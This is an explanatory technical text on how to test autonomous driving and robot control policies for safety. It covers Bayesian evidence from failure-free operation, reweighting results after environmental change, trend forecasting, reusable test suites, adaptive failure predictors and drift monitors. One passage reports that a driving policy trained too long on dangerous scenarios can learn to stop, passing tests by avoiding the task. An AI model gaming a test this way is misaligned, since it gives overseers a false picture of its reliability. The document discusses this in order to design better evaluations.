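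Suppose a new car is equally likely to be safe, causing 0.1 deaths per 100 million miles, or dangerous, causing 3. Over 100 million miles, the safe car has a 90% chance of causing no deaths and the dangerous one has a 5% chance. If the car drives that far without causing a death, the chance that it is safe rises from 50% to 95%.

Now suppose the developer first runs an active search that would expose nine in ten dangerous cars and never wrongly rejects a safe one. If the search finds nothing, the chance that the car is safe is already 91%, and 100 million miles without a death raise it to 99.5%. Without the search, reaching 99.5% would take about 179 million such miles, or 79 million more.

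If the search would expose only half of the dangerous cars, it replaces just 24 million miles. Its value therefore depends on its detection rate, which developers can't infer from the number of simulations. For example, a billion simulated runs without pedestrians can't expose a car that fails to detect them. Developers could estimate the rate by running the same search on cars with known faults, such as earlier versions of the software or a copy whose brakes are set to respond late. They would still need someone who knows driving to choose faults that resemble the ones a new car might have.

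## When the environment or the policy changes after testing

The fifth premise is that the policy and its environment stay as they were during the tests. A car tested in summer will meet ice in winter, its tyres will wear, and its developer may replace the policy several times a year. In the earlier formula for the failure probability, p = ∫ f(x) p_X(x) dx, winter changes the scenario density p_X, because icy starts become more common. Worn tyres change f, the chance of failure in each scenario, because the same icy start becomes harder to handle. New road rules also change f, as do drivers who learn that a robotaxi always gives way. Retraining the policy changes f too, but the engineers know when it happened and can still run the old version for comparison. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning Methods for Nonstationary Environments* (Tomashevskiy, 2026), a survey of policies that keep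 learning in use, gives the standard names, which are covariate shift for a change in the inputs alone and concept drift for a change in how outcomes depend on the inputs.

### When icy starts become more common

The car in the earlier example fails on one icy start in 100 and one ordinary start in a million. With ice making up 0.1% of its starts, it fails 1.1 times in 100,000. If a hard winter raises the share of ice to 5%, the failure probability becomes

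0.95 × 0.000001 + 0.05 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0005,

or one in 2,000. It has risen about 46 times with no change in the policy.

The tester can work this out without running the car again by giving each old outcome a new importance weight, p_new(x)/q(x), where p_new is the winter density and q is the density the tester originally drew from. The precision of the new estimate depends on how many icy starts the old tests included.

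| Original test plan | Rollouts | Icy starts among them | Standard error before winter | Standard error after reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 2.3 million | 2,300 | 20% | 21% |
| Square-root rule | 250,000 | 23,000 | 20% | 7% |

Active testing ran extra tests in icy conditions because ice was dangerous, so its results are more useful for an icy winter than those from the much larger set of random tests. They would be less useful if conditions shifted towards scenarios that the predictor had rated safe.

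Reweighting fails for scenarios that the tester never ran. Suppose winter also brings snow, which replaces 1% of the ordinary starts, and the old tests included none. With no snow results to weight, the estimate stays at about 0.0005, but the true figure could be anything from that to about 0.01, depending on how the car handles snow. A tester who knows how common snow is will at least get a warning, because the weights will average about 0.99 instead of 1. There is no such warning if road surface was never one of the recorded settings, because snowy starts then look like ordinary ones.

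A record without failures has none to reweight, but it still gives an upper confidence limit on the failure rate. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) ask how much a winter of driving without failures should count as evidence about the same car in summer. In their example, adverse conditions make up 14% of winter scenarios and 9% of summer ones. If the car's chance of failure in each kind of condition, adverse or normal, were the same in both seasons, then under the 3/n argument 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure would count as about 945 summer ones.

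They assume much less than that. Their assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter and, for each season, 80% confident that the car fails at most once in 10,000 scenarios. Under the most pessimistic beliefs that fit those statements, 1,000 winter scenarios provide only about as much evidence as 120 summer ones. With 200 failure-free summer scenarios, adding the winter record raises the confidence that the car fails at most once in 1,000 summer scenarios from 84.4% to 89.9%, and further winter driving adds little. The argument also depends on moving to an easier season, so a failure-free summer would do much less to support driving in winter.

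### When the same scenario becomes harder

Now suppose the tyres wear until the car fails on one icy start in 20. The winter failure probability is then 0.0025, but the reweighted estimate is still 0.0005. Adding more old results would make the estimate more precise but would not correct it, because they all come from a car with good tyres.

One solution is to make the cause of the change a scenario setting. If the tester had included tread depth in the scenario and run tests at several depths, worn tyres would be a scenario that had become more common, and reweighting would work again. This requires someone to think of tread depth before testing, and the habits of other drivers are hard to turn into a setting.

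New rules can also change the failure test. Tomashevskiy gives the example of a 40 mph limit chosen for a test environment, which may be dangerous on a faster highway and far too high for off-road driving. If the tester kept full recordings, a program can apply the new rule to the old rollouts without repeating them, because the policy would have driven the same way.

### Forecasting from a trend

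Some changes are gradual enough to forecast even when nobody has measured their cause. Chandak, Jordan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs*, fit a curve to a policy's past performance and extend it:

performance in episode i = w₁φ₁(i) + w₂φ₂(i) + … + noise.

The φ's are fixed functions of time, such as sine waves of different lengths, and the program chooses the weights w that best fit the past results. Testers usually average all the old results, which amounts to fitting a horizontal line. *Optimizing for the Future in Non-Stationary MDPs* (Chandak, Theocharous and colleagues, 2020) had already used such forecasts to train policies. The later method adds a margin of error. It takes the gaps between the curve and the data, flips the sign of each gap at random, adds them back to the curve and fits again. Repeating this many times shows how far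 off the forecast might be.

A legged robot might fall in 1.0%, 1.2%, 1.4%, 1.6% and 1.8% of trials over five successive months. The average is 1.4%, but a straight line through the five rates predicts 2.0% for the sixth month. With 1,000 trials a month, the 95% interval for that forecast runs from roughly 1.2% to 2.8%, so even after 5,000 trials the tester could not be sure that the robot was getting worse. A policy that fails once in 100,000 trials would probably not fail in any of the five months, which would leave no trend to extend.

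The method assumes that performance changes smoothly. Chandak and colleagues expect this to hold for growing friction in a robot's motors or a fading battery, but not when a robot suffers damage, gets new sensors or starts a new task.

The method was tested on a simulated recommender system whose users' interests vary with the seasons. The program decided whether to replace the current policy with a new one, with a target of choosing a worse policy at most 5% of the time. The table shows how often it chose a worse policy.

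| Speed of change | None | Slow | Medium | Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast from the trend | 0% | 4.7% | 6.4% | 6.6% |
| Assume that nothing changes | 0% | 19.8% | 15.3% | 11.9% |

Ignoring change did the most harm when the change was slow. Fast changes made the data so erratic that the evidence was seldom strong enough for the program to replace the policy, whereas slow changes led to wrong conclusions with high confidence. Ignoring wear might therefore be riskier for a tester when a gearbox wears over a year than when it wears in a week. This is an extrapolation, since the experiments covered only recommendations and simulated diabetes treatment.

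In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) warn against basing safety decisions on trends of this kind. They consider the trend in how often human drivers take over from a self-driving car and conclude that extrapolating this trend is useful for planning but not for making claims about safety.

A robot's own behaviour can also cause the change. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* (Chandak, Shankar and colleagues, 2022) describes a robot that earns 10 points a day by running or 8 by walking, but running wears out its motors and lowers all later rewards. If each day of running cut later rewards by 1%, then from the 24th day a robot that always ran would earn less per day than one that always walked. A trend measured while the robot mostly walked would overestimate the later rewards of a policy that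 runs. The paper's method corrects for this by reweighting the records to match the new policy's actions. It assumes that the way performance changes from one episode to the next is fixed.

Tomashevskiy's survey suggests that policies that adapt on their own still need retesting. Most of the methods it covers assume slow, smooth change. Of the 11 methods it tabulates, nine guarantee safety only on average or with some probability, and the other two require someone to specify in advance what the policy must avoid. Tomashevskiy found no work that treats the time a policy takes to adapt as a safety limit, although a car could crash while its policy is still adapting.

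### Reusing tests after retraining

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) counts tests as support for a reliability claim only if they used the same software version. Under this rule, a company that retrains its policy every week would start each week with no usable test evidence. Zhao and colleagues treat a thorough retraining as a change in the failure rate, but they allow that smaller updates might leave the rate roughly constant if a separate, conventional safety system catches most of the policy's mistakes. This is still an approximation, because retraining changes which mistakes the safety system has to catch.

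The knowledge of which scenarios are hard may last longer than the failure rate. The earlier method of learning from weaker versions of a policy relies on this, and Betten, Mazouni and colleagues (2025), in *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning*, use it to build a set of tests for policies that do not exist yet. Their method, Multi-Policy Test Case Selection, runs each candidate test on a group of m policies and scores its difficulty:

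difficulty = (number of policies that fail)/m, or 0 if all of them fail.

A test scores 0.8 if four of five policies fail it, but zero if all five fail, because it may be impossible. To keep the tests varied, the program sorts them into a grid by how differently the policies behave and how confident they are in their actions, and keeps only the hardest test in each cell.

Betten and colleagues tried this on four simplified Atari games. They trained more than 100 policies for each game, used 15 strong ones to select tests, and then ran the tests on 20 others of similar strength. A policy failed a test if its game ended within ten steps. The candidate tests in this table came from MDPFuzz, the fuzzer described earlier, which had searched for failures of a single policy.

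| | Asterix | Breakout | Seaquest | Space Invaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate of the 20 policies, tests chosen with one policy | 42% | 24% | 50% | 88% |
| Increase when 15 policies choose the tests, in percentage points | 5 | 17 | 11 | 6 |
| Candidates that at least one policy passed | 74% | 63% | 89% | 38% |

One policy's failures predicted the other policies' failures fairly well in Space Invaders but poorly in Breakout. Using 15 policies to choose the tests helped in every game. It also removed tests that no policy had passed. Betten and colleagues suspect that many of those tests are impossible.

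Without the grid, keeping only the 2,500 hardest tests for Asterix produced a suite in which one policy accounted for 91% of all passes, so the suite mostly tested for weaknesses that this policy did not have. With the grid, the passes were spread almost evenly across policies. In Space Invaders, the grid raised the number of distinct situations per test from about 2 to 31, but in Breakout it lowered the number slightly.

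All the policies came from the same training program and differed mainly by chance, so the results do not show that the tests would suit a policy trained in another way. The score is also higher for tests that nearly every policy fails, which expose a common weakness but are poor at showing which of two policies is better. The method also needs many runs. One search evaluated 200 candidates on 15 policies in each of 1,000 rounds, a total of three million runs, which would take almost six years on a robot arm at a minute per trial.

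### Adapting the failure predictor

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation*, reuse the failure predictor instead of the tests. Their method, IRTest, starts with a predictor trained on another version of the system or on a system that uses a different algorithm. It draws a fixed share ε of its tests at random from P_X. For each remaining test, it draws scenarios until it finds one whose predicted chance of failure is above a threshold, usually 50%. After every 5,000 tests, it trains the predictor further on the new results.

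They tried it on three simulated tasks: a two-legged walker, three agents chasing a target, and three agents moving to landmarks without colliding. After 150,000 tests, the predictor's ranking score, on the scale used earlier for DreamTest, rose from 0.18 to 0.27 on the walker, from 0.08 to 0.16 on the chase, and from 0.12 to 0.59 on the landmarks.

For smaller test budgets, IRTest mixes three ready-made predictors and learns only how much weight to give each. After 10,000 tests, the mixture scored 0.22, 0.15 and 0.54 on the same tasks, compared with 0.21, 0.10 and 0.21 for further training. But one of the three predictors had been trained on the system under test, and a tester with a new system would not have such a predictor. An equal mixture of the three already scored 0.47 on the landmark task before the first test, so most of the lead on that task came from the choice of predictors.

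The experiments are more informative about how many tests to leave to chance. These are the results for the chase after 150,000 tests.

| Share of random tests | Ranking score | Flagged scenarios that fail | Failures that the predictor flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before adaptation | 0.081 | 6% | 56% |
| None | 0.127 | 35% | 10% |
| 5% | 0.145 | 32% | 14% |
| 20% | 0.156 | 25% | 24% |
| 50% | 0.149 | 15% | 42% |
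| 70% | 0.140 | 11% | 52% |

With no random tests, the predictor learned only from scenarios it already rated as dangerous. It became good at recognising a small group of failures but missed 90% of all failures, and 96% on the walker. Yang and colleagues recommend making 20% of tests random when training the predictor further and 5% when combining ready-made predictors.

The random share also limits the importance weights. A failure in a scenario that the predictor did not flag gets a weight of 1/ε, which is 20 for a share of 5% and 5 for a share of 20%. This gives testers who want to estimate risk after retraining a second reason to prefer the larger share.

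IRTest still depends on a reasonable starting predictor, and it assumes that failure means the same thing for the old and new systems. It also needs far more tests than are practical on most robots. At a minute per trial, 10,000 tests take a week of continuous testing and 150,000 take more than three months.

### Why a fixed test suite goes stale

A suite of hard tests is also useful for training, but once engineers train on it, a good score is only weak evidence that the policy is reliable. Suppose a policy fails in 1% of all scenarios, and the suite contains 200 of its failures. Engineers retrain the policy until it passes all 200. It may have learned to handle every similar scenario, or it may have learned only those 200 and still fail almost 1% of the time. It would get a perfect score on the suite either way, but in the second case, 300 new random tests would have about a 95% chance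 of finding at least one failure.

Retraining a policy on its weak spots can improve it in other conditions too, or make it worse there. When Majumdar and colleagues gave a robot arm extra training in the three conditions where they expected it to do worst, its success rate there rose two- to sevenfold. It also rose two- to fivefold in some conditions where they had collected no new data. But when Kang and colleagues retrained a walker on crashes that one search method had found, that method then found fewer crashes while random testing found more.

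A policy can also pass a test by avoiding the task. *ScenePilot* (2026), which generates dangerous traffic scenarios, notes that training a driving policy on them for too long can produce a car that stops. *ScenePilot* therefore chooses the version of the policy with the fewest collisions among those that complete more than 30% of the route on average, because the dangerous events usually come after that point. A car that stops just past 30% of the route could still qualify.

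Betten and colleagues hope that developers will share suites like theirs, which would expose the tests to this kind of training. The difficulty scores would also go out of date. In a year, every policy may pass a test that 14 of 15 fail today, and that test would then reveal no failures.

Some newer systems replace the tests as the policy changes. *SPHINX* (2026) runs each retrained driving policy and uses its new failures to generate the next scenarios. *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) measures where the policy fails after every round of training and uses the results to decide what data to create next. This keeps the tests relevant, but the same loop supplies both the tests and the training data. Engineers still need a separate set of scenarios that is never used for training, and they have to replace that set if they repeatedly use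 it to choose between policies.

### When to test again

Engineers know when they have retrained a policy, but they may not notice a change in the environment. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes monitoring the cars after approval to check that they still meet the criteria used to approve them.

It is hard to tell whether a few bad runs are bad luck or a sign of a real change. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a series of bets. A program ranks each new run by how strange it is compared with earlier ones and turns the rank into a number u between 0 and 1, with low numbers for strange runs. If nothing has changed, every value of u is equally likely. To bet that runs will be strange, the program starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it by 1.5 − u after each run. Without a real change, the stake does not grow on average,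 and the chance that it ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. If the runs become strange enough that u is usually about 0.05, the stake passes 100 after about 13 runs and the program raises an alarm.

WATCH also helps to identify the cause. One monitor tracks only the inputs, while the other tracks inputs and outcomes together and reweights earlier data when the inputs shift mildly. An alarm from the second monitor alone suggests that the same scenarios now have different outcomes. An alarm together with a large shift in the inputs suggests that the new scenarios are unlike any in the earlier data. Prinster and colleagues developed WATCH for prediction models, such as one that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis. For a policy that rarely fails, a monitor would need a graded score, such as the smallest gap to another vehicle, because pass-or-fail results would take thousands of runs to reveal even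 a 46-fold rise in the failure rate.

The cause determines which tests are worth repeating.

| Change | Use of the old results | Tests to run next |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar scenarios become more common | Reweight them | None, unless the margin of error is too wide |
| A new kind of scenario appears | None for that scenario | The new scenarios only |
| The same scenarios become harder | Find the narrow passes | Narrow passes first, then random tests |
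| Engineers retrain the policy | Guide the search | Old failures, a new active search and random tests |

The random tests are meant to catch failures that cannot be predicted from the old results. Suppose retraining has introduced a failure in 5% of scenarios, none of which the predictor flags. If 20 of 100 trials are random, the chance of hitting at least one of these scenarios is 64%, compared with 23% if only 5 are random.

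Results from the previous version can make the estimate from the random trials more precise. The tester runs the new policy on some of the old scenarios and uses the old version as a proxy, with the control variates described earlier. The gain in precision depends on how strongly the two versions' results correlate. The humanoid counts that Xu and colleagues report for DreamTest imply a correlation of about 0.38 between results from training and those of the final policy, which would reduce the variance by only 14%. Results from two successive releases should correlate more strongly, so the reduction should be larger.

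A company can also limit harm while it gathers new evidence. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes staged deployment, in which a new version starts with little exposure and gets more as its record of safe operation grows. Staged deployment suits a fleet of cars better than a single expensive robot.

On hardware, the length of a trial may determine how often engineers can change the policy. Showing that a new version fails less than 1% of the time takes about 300 random trials without a failure. A robot arm that takes one minute per trial needs five hours, which is feasible every week. A robot that takes two hours per trial needs 25 days of continuous testing, so a team that retrained it weekly would never finish testing one version before the next was ready.
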